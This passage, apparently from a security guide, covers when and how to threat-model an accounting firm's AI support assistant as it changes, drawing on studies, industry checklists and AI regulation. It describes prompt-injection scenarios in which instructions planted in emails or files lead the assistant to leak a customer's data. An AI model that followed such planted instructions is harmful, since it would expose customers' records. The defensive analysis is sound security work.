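The data stop at delivery, so they don't cover the period for which Pressman gives his highest ratios. They also don't account for how severe a defect was, and about a quarter of the fixes only changed documentation.

### Bugs and design flaws

The typical design defect in the table took 11 minutes to find, fix and check, so it can't be the kind of flaw that the accounting firm found in its session, when it dropped the search across all customers' notes. Removing that search after the support desk had come to rely on it would have meant new software, retraining and an argument with the directors.

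The way teams log defects makes such flaws even harder to see. In the Team Software Process, a defect is a change that someone made to correct the product. If a team finds a design flaw late, decides that a rebuild is too expensive and accepts the risk, it makes no change, so it logs no defect. The data may therefore omit the late flaws that would have been most expensive to fix.

Menzies and colleagues make a similar reservation about architecture, the basic structure on which everything else rests. Bad early decisions in the design of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change, they note, while teams can keep revising its radar displays. They also cite a missile defence system of about a million lines of code, where design changes took roughly twice the effort of changes to code and tests. Costs there rose only slowly over time, which Boehm himself credited to a process that removed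 architectural risks early. This is one project, explained by a committed supporter, but it does concern architectural flaws, which are the relevant kind.

By a rough calculation, whether a session would save the accounting firm time depends heavily on the savings it assumes. A two-hour session with six people takes 12 person-hours. If late fixes take 100 times as long, catching one flaw that takes 11 minutes to fix early would save about 18 hours, more than the session takes. With the medians for design defects, catching a flaw at design review instead of in system testing saves two minutes, so the session would need to find 360 flaws to break even. Preventing one rebuild that takes two engineers a week would also save more time than the session takes.

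So the evidence doesn't support a general multiplier for the savings, and a manager who asks for a session because "bugs cost 100 times more later" is relying on a figure without a source. The argument for modelling while design choices are still open has better support, though it rests on reasoning and a few cases, and no one has measured it across projects. It is also usually worded too strongly. Few choices close for good, since a firm with enough money can rebuild almost anything, but they become too expensive for the team to change in practice. A team can check this for each choice by asking what will depend on it in six months.

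Neither argument covers the harm from an attack. If a competitor reads a customer's invoices, the disclosure can't be undone, and no table of repair times includes that loss. A threat-modelling session can prevent this harm if it is held before customers' data are at risk, even in the week before launch. The harm is therefore a reason to threat-model before release, but it doesn't settle whether to do so before building.

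### What studies of threat modelling have measured

An early session can only save money on the threats it finds. Scandariato and colleagues measured how many threats people find with STRIDE, using 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed the design of a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two experts then checked every threat against a catalogue.

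On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were valid (precision), but the teams found only 36% of the kinds of threat that applied (recall). Individual teams missed between two and 52 kinds. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students rated the method as easy to moderately difficult and didn't seem to realise how much they had overlooked.

Each student team spent about 25 person-hours, half of it on writing up. The accounting firm's two-hour session with six people takes 12 person-hours, about as much as each team spent finding threats. Experienced staff who know the product may do better than students, but the firm still shouldn't assume its table lists every threat.

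In the third year, 16 other students in four teams analysed a later version of the same system, which by then had controls for logging in and for access rights. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing two moments in a project. The later analysis took about 74 hours per team, and precision fell to 76% and recall to 31%. This doesn't prove that late sessions take three times as long, because the diagrams were also more than three times as large, the students were different, and one expert marked the work instead of two. Scandariato and colleagues wanted to see whether their results held for a more developed system, and they drew no conclusion about timing.

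The same four teams wrote security requirements before the STRIDE analysis and again after it. Beforehand, every team assumed that users would log in somehow, although the assignment told them to address login. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real service. They also added second layers of protection in case the access rules failed. The researchers call this a preliminary observation, because they watched only a few teams and controlled the conditions loosely. Still, it suggests that an analysis can change what a team asks for, which is most valuable before the team has built the system.

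Other experiments vary the method of threat modelling but not its timing. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* compares two ways of working through a diagram. Its precision and recall are close to those of the student teams, though differences in set-up rule out a direct comparison. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) had industry practitioners rank risks at either the start or the end of the analysis. Those who ranked first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed the feasibility of attacks more closely, while those who ranked last found more low-priority threats and finished earlier. This result favours starting a short design review with the worst outcomes.

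Field studies offer even less evidence about early sessions. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens and colleagues, 2018) describes introducing threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, whose staff defend digital systems the city already runs, so it can't show what modelling at design review saves. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organisations and notes that few studies look at the scheduling or frequency of threat modelling.

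Their interviews do reveal a weakness in the argument that modelling early brings savings. Following up on threats was mostly left to each team and depended on the product owner's priorities. Penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into a system, tended to find known issues that the teams had never resolved. A team that finds a flaw at design review but fixes it a year later bears the cost of a late fix as well as the early session. The interviewees also valued the sessions for teaching developers to think about threats, a benefit that doesn't depend on the cost of fixes. All of them worked in security, so developers might judge the sessions differently.

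### Studies of AI systems

Recent experiments on AI systems compare tools and methods. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two programs deliberately built with flaws. One is a mock bank with an AI customer-support feature, so it is a fair stand-in for the accounting firm's assistant. The researchers gave each tool the design but not the list of flaws, and an expert counted how many of the bank's 63 flaws matched a threat the tool had named.

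Microsoft's long-established tool found 35 of the 63 flaws and missed all ten in the AI support feature. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model, found 46 from the data-flow diagram alone. With extra project documents it found 52 to 54, and 58 when they combined two runs. So this tool found almost three-quarters of the flaws from the kind of drawing a team has at design review.

That figure is probably too generous for a real design review. The diagram described a finished program, so it had none of the guesses and blank labels found in a diagram of a planned one. The scoring didn't penalise false alarms, and the researchers built the winning tool. The language model behind it might also have been trained on the bank program, although the researchers changed the program's name to reduce that risk.

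Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, who applied three methods to a company's email-processing product, also didn't examine timing. Their literature search in June 2025 found eight methods for threat-modelling AI systems. The developers of six had tried them on case studies, one had a proof of concept and one had a usability study, so nobody had tested whether any of them works better early or late. The seven practitioners they surveyed read a finished report and didn't hold a threat-modelling session themselves.

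A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment comparing threat-modelling sessions at different stages of an AI system's development, though one may exist elsewhere. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. One group of teams could analyse a proposal like the accounting firm's four pages, and another group could analyse the working assistant. The researchers would count the threats each group found and, more importantly, the changes each group still managed to get made.

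## Deciding which later changes need a new threat model

Once the support desk uses the assistant every day, the accounting firm changes it most weeks. An engineer rewords the prompt, somebody adds product manuals, or the product manager asks for bold text in drafts. Nobody will hold a two-hour threat-modeling session for each change. But even a change that looks small can make the threat model wrong, so the team needs a quick way to spot the ones that do.

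### Questions that security firms already use

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL*, a security consultancy's guide for its clients, has four questions to ask about any change:

- Does it add a component, such as a module or an outside service?
- Does it add a trust zone, meaning a group of parts that an attacker could move between freely?
- Does it add a threat actor, such as a new kind of user?
- Does it add a connection between parts in different trust zones?

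Each "yes" answer leads to specific edits. For a new component, the team asks whether someone who broke into another part of the zone would automatically get into the new component. If so, the component belongs in that zone; otherwise, it may need its own. For a new connection, the team records its encryption and login, and which threat actors can reach it.

These questions work for changes that add something but can miss changes that remove something. When the firm stops requiring an employee to approve routine replies, it adds no component, zone, connection or kind of user, so a team could truthfully answer no to all four. Trail of Bits tells clients to keep their security assumptions up to date, but its guide has them check those assumptions against new connections, and this change adds none.

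*4 threat modeling questions to ask before your next Agile sprint* (2016), from the software company Synopsys, lists questions that can help with this decision. They cover whether the assets, the security controls, the attack surface (the points where an attacker can get in) or the threat agents have changed. Removing an approval step changes a security control, so the answer in that case is yes. However, the questions are broad enough that a cautious engineer could answer yes for almost any edit.

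*It's Time to Make Cloud Threat Modeling Continuous* (2025), from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, has a longer list, with eleven triggers in a table. The table gives the information to gather, the output to produce and the owners for each trigger. One trigger is an "AI lifecycle event", such as a new model or new tools. When one occurs, the team collects the model's documentation, details of where its data came from, the prompts and tools, and any guardrails. It uses these to produce a list of threats such as prompt injection and data leakage, the safeguards against them, and a test plan. Other triggers include changes to permissions, new sources of personal data and changes by a cloud provider.

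The table is useful for spotting triggers but doesn't separate large ones from small ones. For example, a tool that emails customers and a tool that returns today's date fall under the same row.

### A test with three outcomes

The accounting firm combines these lists with its assumption record. Whoever proposes a change first writes one sentence on what the assistant will read, do, keep or show that it doesn't now, or who will stop checking it. The team then works through three steps:

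1. Would the change make an entry in the assumption record false, or break a "never do" limit? If so, hold a full session.
2. Would it add a component, a trust zone, a threat actor or a connection across a trust boundary, or change or remove a control? If not, take no action beyond noting the change.
3. Do existing controls outside the model cover every threat that the addition or alteration brings? If so, amend the threat model. If they don't, or nobody is sure, hold a full session.

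Checking the record comes first because it takes a minute and catches removals. The comparison with existing controls comes from Synopsys, which advises that a new asset can share an existing control if the asset is similar enough to what that control protects. For an AI system, the control should also sit outside the model, as the controls for the "never do" limits do.

To amend the threat model, one person redraws the diagram, adds or edits rows in the threat table and has a colleague read the result, which might take 20 minutes. A full session brings back the people from design review, but it can be shorter than the original because it starts from the assumption that became false and the threats the team had used that assumption to rule out. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a playbook for systems of AI agents, limits the work in a similar way. The team returns to the architecture stage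 for a new component, to the stage after that for a new threat actor, and only to the check on a mitigation's code when that code changes. The team starts over only when a major redesign comes with a change in the system's business purpose or in the firm's tolerance for risk.

The table below applies the test to eleven changes. Most of the forty edits in an ordinary month would look like the first two rows, but the harder cases are more instructive.

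| Proposed change | What the team finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A security patch for the draft screen | It adds nothing and leaves every control in place | No action |
| A reworded system prompt that asks for shorter drafts | The limits outside the model are the same | No action, if saved test cases still pass |
| Product manuals that only the firm's staff can edit | A new store and a new flow, which the read-only account covers | Amend |
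| A shared folder where outside accountants upload files | Files about several customers sit together, so the assistant could retrieve the wrong customer's | Full session |
| A read-only tool that fetches tax rates from a public website | The server needs a route to the internet | Full session |
| A new model version from the supplier | No assumption depends on the model's behaviour, but one accepted risk does | Amend, after running the test cases |
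| Bold text and lists in drafts | The screen no longer shows plain text | Full session |
| Support for customers who write in Polish | Most staff can't judge a Polish draft | Full session |
| Agency workers on the support desk in tax season | They aren't the firm's own staff | Full session |
| A tool that sends email | The assistant gains an outbound channel | Full session |
| Routine replies that go out unread | No employee reads every draft any more | Full session |

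The system prompt, the standing instructions that the firm puts before each request, is harder to classify than its row suggests. Suppose the firm's software puts markers around customers' emails to label them as outside text. Such markers helped cut successful attacks in the chatbot test by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, but an engineer tidying the prompt could delete them as clutter. Microsoft treats the software that assembles the prompt as a security boundary in its own right, because trust assumptions build up there unnoticed. So the team should ask whether an edit changes only the wording or also how the software puts the pieces together. An edit that deletes the markers removes a control, so it no longer qualifies for "no action".

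For a document source, the team has to find out who can write to it and whose information it holds. Both questions are easy to answer for staff manuals. Outside accountants are new threat actors, but the reviewers already assumed that the model may follow any planted instruction, so adding the accountants would only require an amendment if that were the only change. However, one accountant often serves several of the firm's customers, so a search of the folder could bring a second customer's accounts into a draft, which would break a "never do" limit.

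The tax-rate tool gets a full session even though it is read-only, which means only that it can't change the data it looks up. It still sends requests to an outside website, and those requests can include text the model wrote. If a planted instruction tells the model to include a customer's bank details, the tool can send them to that website.

Nobody edits the assumption record for the Polish customers, and an employee still reads every draft. But the entry is there so that a person can stop a wrong draft, and someone who depends on machine translation can't reliably do that. Microsoft also warns that models perform unevenly across languages. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) lists users who turn out to lack a skill that the product relied on as a reason to update its threat model. The support lead is more likely than an engineer to notice a missing skill, which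 is a reason to show her the proposed changes too.

The test may well flag the agency workers unnecessarily. If they sign the same contracts and get the same logins as permanent staff, the session can end after ten minutes. The team would still leave with a better assumption, that everyone with a support login may see every record the assistant reads.

### How often to review

Practitioners disagree about how often to revisit a threat model. Some model threats only once, at design, while others revisit the model on a fixed schedule, after specific events, or with every change.

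Threat-modelling once takes the least work, and it suits a system that doesn't change. OWASP's archived guide *Threat Risk Modeling* advises that the answers to "what can go wrong?" are unlikely to change if a team adds no processes or data flows and changes neither the architecture nor the structure of the data. But AI systems rarely stay the same. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes "threat model drift", in which one developer adds a tool, another edits the system prompt and a third turns on memory. Each change may be reasonable, but together they make the system different from the one originally analysed.

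A system's risks can also change even if nobody changes the system. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that can record messages otherwise stored only in encrypted form. If the accounting firm's computers started recording their screens, every invoice in a draft would also be saved in the recordings, although the assistant hadn't changed.

Scheduled reviews catch changes like that because they don't depend on anyone noticing them. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest a periodic review, such as an annual one, and the Cloud Security Alliance suggests a quarterly refresh for the most critical systems. The MAESTRO playbook also sets intervals for individual risks, from monthly for critical risks that remain after mitigation to yearly for low ones. But a change that goes live at a random point in a quarterly cycle waits about six and a half weeks for review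 on average, and one in a yearly cycle waits about six months. By then staff rely on it, and an attacker has had weeks to use it.

With triggers, a team doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled review. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that they turn threat modelling from a calendar activity into a "signal-driven" one. But triggers work only if somebody recognises the signal, and the person who proposes a change usually has a deadline and a reason to think the change is minor. Gradual changes, such as staff reading drafts less carefully each month, may never produce a signal. The Alliance's table of triggers includes a quarterly refresh, so its approach still includes scheduled reviews.

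Reviewing every change removes the need to judge which ones matter. *Threat models must be documented and reviewed for each application release* (STIG Viewer, 2025) reproduces a US defence rule that takes roughly this position. The rule also requires updates when the design changes or new threats appear. Reviewing everything usually fails because it exhausts the reviewers. If the accounting firm gave all forty monthly edits a two-hour session with six people, it would spend 480 person-hours a month, about three full-time jobs. OWASP's archived guide calls threat modelling in every sprint, a work cycle of a few weeks, "overwhelming", and overwhelmed people start to treat the reviews as a formality.

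Even a team that managed to threat-model every sprint would miss some changes. *When to Threat Model*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that "every sprint" doesn't help with a supply chain, since suppliers don't work to their customers' schedules.

These positions conflict less if the check for whether a threat model needs updating is separate from the threat-modelling session. The defence rule requires a review for each release but an update only when one is needed, and a short test can serve as that review. The accounting firm applies the test to every change, which takes 80 minutes a month at two minutes per change, and holds a session only when the test shows that one is needed. Every six months the team also checks whether each entry in its assumption record is still true. A law, standard or contract may require a reassessment after certain changes whatever the test's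 outcome, so the firm adds those changes to its list of triggers.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

Some changes are so frequent that even a two-minute check becomes a nuisance. The team can approve a whole class of them in advance if limits outside the model will hold no matter what any of the changes does. IT departments have long handled routine work such as security patches this way, and they call such a pre-approved change a "standard change".

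The accounting firm lets the support lead reword the system prompt whenever she likes, because no wording can give the assistant a mail connection or another customer's records. It couldn't allow this if the prompt were the only thing keeping customers' records apart. The firm has also approved all new handbook pages in advance, as long as only staff can edit the handbook.

An automatic test should be able to determine whether a change belongs to the class, for instance by checking which files it touches. "Minor changes" doesn't work as a class because the person who wants the change decides what is minor.

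A pre-approved class of changes usually goes wrong when its conditions change and nobody notices. Suppose the support lead lets a partner company edit the handbook to keep its own chapter current. Each new page still looks like a pre-approved change, but an outsider may now have written it. The firm's automatic test therefore checks who can edit the handbook as well as where the page is. The approval for rewording the prompt expires when the assistant gets its first tool, because the wording could then affect what the assistant does as well as what it drafts.

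### Who runs the check, and when

If nobody is responsible for applying the test, it will be forgotten in a busy month. Trail of Bits suggests making one person responsible for keeping the threat model current, such as a security engineer who knows both the team and the system. The Cloud Security Alliance's table gives most triggers two or more owners. For an AI lifecycle event, it lists the AI engineers and the security architects, and each group may assume that the other has dealt with it. A small firm does better with one owner. At the accounting firm, the lead engineer is responsible for the threat model, and the support lead looks after the entry about reading drafts because she would notice it failing.

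The person who proposes a change answers the questions, and the owner confirms the answers. If the product manager who wanted the email tool also decided whether it needed a session, his deadline could influence the decision.

The check also needs a fixed place in the work. Trail of Bits recommends that project leads create two tickets for updating the threat model alongside those for a new feature, one for when the design is finished and another for when the code is. Where teams design and build in one go, it recommends an "update the threat model" step before each merge, when a change joins the main version of the software. The accounting firm keeps its diagram and assumption record in the same repository as the code, so reviewers see code changes and the matching threat model changes together, and it blocks the merge if the answer to the check is empty.

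A merge check still comes too late for some changes. To build the email tool, an engineer needs a working login for the mail server, and he may have it for three weeks before he merges anything. If he tests with copies of real customer emails, a planted instruction in one of them could make the tool send data out before the merge. The firm should run the check before anyone grants the access. The simplest way is for the administrator who issues logins and permissions to ask for the ticket with the completed check and refuse access without it. This also covers permissions that somebody changes in a cloud provider's control panel, which never go through a code merge.

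A late check, like a late session, can also change much less. Trail of Bits has teams ask whether each new connection could let existing actors gain new privileges, reach new data or make new outside connections. If a team finds such a risk while the tool is still a proposal, the engineer can narrow the tool's permissions before anyone relies on them.

### Changes that no release announces

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists several things that can change an AI system's behaviour over time, including shifts in what users send, feedback loops, updates to the documents it searches, gradual changes to its configuration, and changes by suppliers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) observes that many of these can happen without any visible change to the code of the product that uses the model. A check made only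 when code is merged will therefore miss them.

Supplier updates are the best-documented case. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers can change a model, its safety policies or the software that runs it while customers keep calling the same address. It cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic described three faults in its service, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. It also cites measurements of GPT-4 in which the share of generated code that ran as written fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. An engineer at the accounting firm would not be allowed to make a change nearly that large without a test.

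The researchers propose that the firm using the model write down the behaviour it needs, build a set of tests for each kind of risk, and block an update if any set falls below its threshold. The sets are separate because a better average can hide a failure in one area. The researchers tried this by hand with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across versions, while tasks that required strictly formatted output changed more. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The researchers suggest that the provider had changed something without announcing it. It could also have been chance, since the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another within the same trial.

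*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, has a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here x is a request, g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for it, and g_t+1(x) is the next version's choice. D is the probability that the two differ, which a team can estimate as the share of saved test requests whose outcome changes. For the accounting firm, the outcomes might be writing a draft, asking the customer for more details and passing the case to a specialist. If the firm runs 200 saved emails through the old and new models and 11 get a different outcome, D is 11/200, or 5.5%. The support lead then reads those 11 cases, because some changes may be improvements. Running the old model twice first helps, because if 8 of the 200 outcomes differ between those two runs, most of the 11 could be noise.

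The measure covers only the type of outcome. A draft that includes a customer's full bank details still counts as a draft, so the framework also scores the answers. A small test set is also unlikely to catch rare failures. If a new model leaks something in one draft out of 10,000, 200 saved cases have about a 2% chance of including a leak. Tests of this size can reveal a broad change in behaviour, but the firm still has to rely on its limits outside the model to prevent rare leaks.

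Papers disagree on how to respond to a new model version. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has the strictest approach. It would suspend an agent immediately, discard the record of normal behaviour used to monitor it, and reinstate it only after fresh validation. It allows no waiver for the top two tiers of agents. This approach works only if someone notices the new version, which a silent update prevents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats model updates as security-relevant events, especially where a system has tools or private data. It also recommends that teams test updates to searchable documents for planted content and wrong permissions.

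Suspending the first version of the accounting firm's assistant would be excessive. The reviewers assumed that any model might follow any instruction, so none of the five assumptions depends on which model is running. The accepted risk of wrong drafts about tax deadlines does depend on the model, because the firm accepted it based on how often staff had to correct the old one. The team runs the saved cases, looks again at the number of corrections and amends the entry. Once the assistant can send email unattended, the firm will have more reason to suspend it before testing.

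Other silent changes need their own checks. Every night, an automatic check compares the permissions the assistant's account holds with the permissions file. The monthly comparison of drafts with sent emails, which the firm planned at design review, shows whether staff still correct the drafts. Kohnfelder and Shostack advise updating a threat model after a prominent incident at another company if the same kind of attack might work against yours, or when someone publishes a script that makes easy an attack that once needed skill. The lead engineer sets aside half an hour a month to look for such news.

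### AI tools that update threat models

Several companies already use AI to keep their threat models current. GitLab's threat-modelling agent updates threat models as well as drafting them, and staff can ask it to add threats for a new function or a changed trust boundary. The agent also scores the threat model against a 22-point checklist. The Norwegian energy company Equinor suggests that teams first hold a joint session on an online whiteboard. They then store the threat model as a machine-readable file beside the code, and an AI assistant helps them review and update it as they commit changes.

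Leath and Huang go further and make the analysis part of merging code. Their tool, TITO, scans code for patterns such as model calls, tool lists and agent memory. When a developer proposes a change, TITO compares the threats before and after, posts only the new ones, and can block the merge if any of those are serious. Reporting every threat on each change would repeat known findings, and developers would tire of the alerts. Scanning a sample agent with five tools took about three seconds and found nine threats.

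Leath and Huang built the tool they describe, and they report no measurements of how many real threats it finds or how many of its alarms are false. They say that teams who use it start adding checks earlier, but they give no figures for that. The tool reads only code, so it could detect a new mail connection but not that staff had stopped reading drafts.

Controlled studies mostly test tasks other than updating a threat model. Adamov and colleagues, for example, measured how well their tool creates a threat model for a mock bank. Their figures still suggest a problem for updating. Two versions of the tool's prompt found 54 and 52 of the bank's flaws, and 58 between them. If the combined result is simply the two lists merged, the second version found four flaws that the first missed, and missed six that the first found. A team that treated the lists as "before" and "after" would see four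 new threats and six that had disappeared, although the bank hadn't changed. Differences between two AI-written threat models may therefore come from the prompt or from chance, as well as from a change to the system. It is safer to give the tool the existing threat model and a description of the change, and to have a person confirm any deletions it proposes.

Two other studies give reasons for caution. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested how well models sort threats into the six STRIDE categories. Some answers used invented categories, cited references that don't exist or gave explanations that contradicted their labels. The study concludes that these models shouldn't act as threat modellers on their own, even when their average scores look reasonable. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) examines automated security reviews of code changes. A reviewer can correctly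 reject a malicious change without finding what is wrong with it, and the developer would then fix the wrong thing and resubmit the change.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to an email-processing product and found that they gave limited support for software supply chain threats and human-centred ones. At the accounting firm, those would be the silent model update and the employee who no longer reads drafts, and a merge check misses both. An AI assistant can usefully answer the question about new components and connections, because the evidence is in the code, but the owner should answer the question about the assumption record himself.

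### A running system without a threat model

The test requires an existing threat model to compare a change with. Synopsys says its questions presuppose one, and the other lists do too. If the accounting firm had skipped design review, it would have no record of its assumptions and could not tell whether a change had made any of them false.

If the system has no threat model, the next proposed change should get a full session whatever its size, unless it is an urgent fix. Kohnfelder and Shostack say the best time to start is now, and OWASP has the motto "the sooner the better, but never too late". A proposed change also gives the session a practical purpose, because someone in the room wants an answer about it.

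A late first session has one advantage over design review, because the team can examine the actual system. Microsoft suggests three starting points, and the team can use evidence from the system for each. To map where untrusted data enters, the team prints everything the model received for one real case and marks who wrote each part. To set "never do" boundaries, it lists what the assistant's account can do today, checking the account itself rather than the documentation. To plan detection and response, it asks how anyone would have known if last month's drafts had contained another customer's invoices.

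While a system is still changing, Trail of Bits recommends recording at least the trust zones, the threat actors, the connections between zones and the assumptions that security depends on. The detailed list of components can wait until the system is stable. For the assistant, this record would fit on two pages, and it is enough to run the test on the change after this one.

Some weaknesses will be too expensive to fix by then. In Kohnfelder and Shostack's experience, publishing a threat model is risky only when a team has modelled a product after release and found a weakness it must keep for compatibility with older versions. They advise telling customers about the weakness so that customers can plan an upgrade to a safer version. Similarly, if the accounting firm can't yet narrow the assistant's access, it should tell its support desk that a draft may contain the wrong customer's data.

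### When there is time for only one session

Some teams will get only one threat-modeling session and have to choose between design review and a later change. The session belongs at design review if the first version can already send, change or delete things without a person involved, because harm can then begin at launch. It also belongs there if the first version will mix several customers' data in ways that are hard to separate later.

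For a system like the accounting firm's, a single session is better held just before the first change that lets data leave or lets the assistant act. If the firm skipped the design session, it would probably build the search across all customers' notes and have to remove it later, which is expensive but possible. If it skipped the session on the email tool, a planted instruction might send one customer's invoices to another, which can't be undone. The firm should still hold the session while the email tool is a proposal, because a session about a finished tool mostly ends with the firm accepting the risks it finds.

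There is also a good case for holding a design session, because it creates the record of assumptions. Without that record, nobody may recognise the email tool as a trigger for a new threat model. A team that skips the session can reduce this risk if one engineer spends half an hour at design review writing down where the text comes from, what the assistant's account can do and which facts its safety depends on. A colleague should read the result. This shorter record will miss what the support lead knows about staff pasting emails into notes, but the team can check later changes against it.

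The firm could also split the time, with an hour at design and an hour before adding the email tool. In the student study by Scandariato and colleagues, teams that spent longer didn't find more threats, so halving a session might lose fewer threats than expected. That is weak evidence, because those teams had far more time than the six person-hours the firm would have in each session. A one-hour session would also have to skip the full pass through the diagram and instead follow a planted instruction from a customer's email to the worst place it could reach.

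## What standards and laws say about timing

The accounting firm made up its own test for changes, but official texts also specify when to assess threats. Those that deal directly with AI security are nearly all voluntary, and the binding laws mostly cover systems riskier than a support assistant. The firm still needs to know the voluntary standards because a large customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract.

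### The European standard and the UK code

The most specific wording on timing is in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard usually called EN 304 223. ETSI, which writes telecommunications and computing standards, developed it from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and adopted it on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards.

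ETSI defines threat modelling as identifying and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases". A later provision also requires it whenever "a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated", even long after launch, so a team can't treat its threat model as finished at launch. ETSI copied the provision's wording exactly from provision 3.1.1 of the UK code. The definition and the provision are consistent if every later change has a small design phase of its own.

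Both texts use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Assessing a changed setting is a requirement, but reviewing and updating the threat model regularly is only a recommendation. Another recommendation is that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing and evaluation. That recommendation doesn't include threat modelling, so the accounting firm could follow it by running its 200 saved emails through a new model without reviewing its threat model. ETSI doesn't define "major".

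Four more requirements bear on timing:

- While deciding whether to create an AI system, the organisation documents the need for it, its security risks and the planned mitigations. The accounting firm's session before design review would meet this.
- If it uses an outside component, it assesses the risks specific to AI.
- If the system will interact with other systems or data sources, it grants only the permissions the system needs and assesses their risks.
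- If human oversight is one of the controls on a risk, it maintains technical measures that make the oversight work.

None of this is law. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports, which suggests that following it wouldn't by itself prove compliance with an EU law. The news service Wired-Gov reported that the UK would soon align its code with the standard, and that ETSI was still developing the specification for checking whether an organisation conforms.

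### What the UK guide adds

The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned from the security architect Sotiropoulos, defines "regularly" as a frequency that depends on the system's risks and operational needs. This ranges from continuous, daily or weekly action for high risks to quarterly or annual action for lower ones, so each organisation sets its own interval. The accounting firm's six-monthly check of its assumption record is defensible while employees send every reply, but harder to defend once replies go out without an employee reading them.

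The guide applies each provision to four imagined organisations. For provision 3.1.1, a chatbot owner assesses the risk of injection attacks when it turns on or modifies a user feedback feature. A fraud-detection company does the same when it changes a detection threshold. A model provider assesses new login settings, and a small organisation with its own model assesses a decision to allow plugins.

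A detection threshold can be a single number, so these examples cover even small changes. On that reading, most of the accounting firm's forty monthly edits would need an assessment, including a reworded prompt. The firm can probably still comply without holding forty threat-modeling sessions. The provision requires it to address any risks that arise, and a two-minute check that finds none is arguably enough.

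The guide is stricter about connecting an AI system to others. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every proposed integration with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with that access. He also wants the team to consider what happens if the system uses its integrations in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. Elsewhere in the guide, a firm switches off its chatbot's email function after an attacker abuses it through prompt injection. The accounting firm's email tool could be abused the same way.

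The guide matches human oversight of autonomous actions to their impact. For a chatbot that books appointments or orders office supplies, it calls for an override so that a person can cancel afterwards. For one that offers customers personalised packages, it calls for an operator to approve each offer first, because the legal and reputational risks are high. This doesn't settle how to oversee routine support replies, which look low-risk but can't be taken back if they include another customer's invoice.

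The guide also recommends a formal review of the threat model before each major deployment, but treats this as not applicable to the small organisation in its examples, which can use free templates instead. A small firm with a lot of sensitive data could easily take that as permission to skip the review.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its risk-management duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) lists the areas in which stand-alone systems can fall into this class: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Customer support isn't among them, so the accounting firm's assistant probably isn't high-risk.

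Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. It must review and update its risk management regularly, but the Act does not specify how often.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The amended Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change made after the system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter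 the purpose for which the system was assessed.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), the leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

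Even then, the definition will be hard to apply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the think tank CERRE, includes the case of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. Its staff use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data, and Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. Under the UK provision, it would clearly count as a changed setting.

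In another case, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. Yet the alarm system may now work worse, because its vendor tested it against the old estimates. Each vendor may have done what the Act requires without anyone having examined how the systems work together.

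Schnurr's analysis also applies to assistants that gain tools. When the provider of a general-purpose chat system adds tool use and planning, there is usually no earlier conformity assessment to compare the new version with. He concludes that the framework doesn't apply neatly to systems outside the high-risk class.

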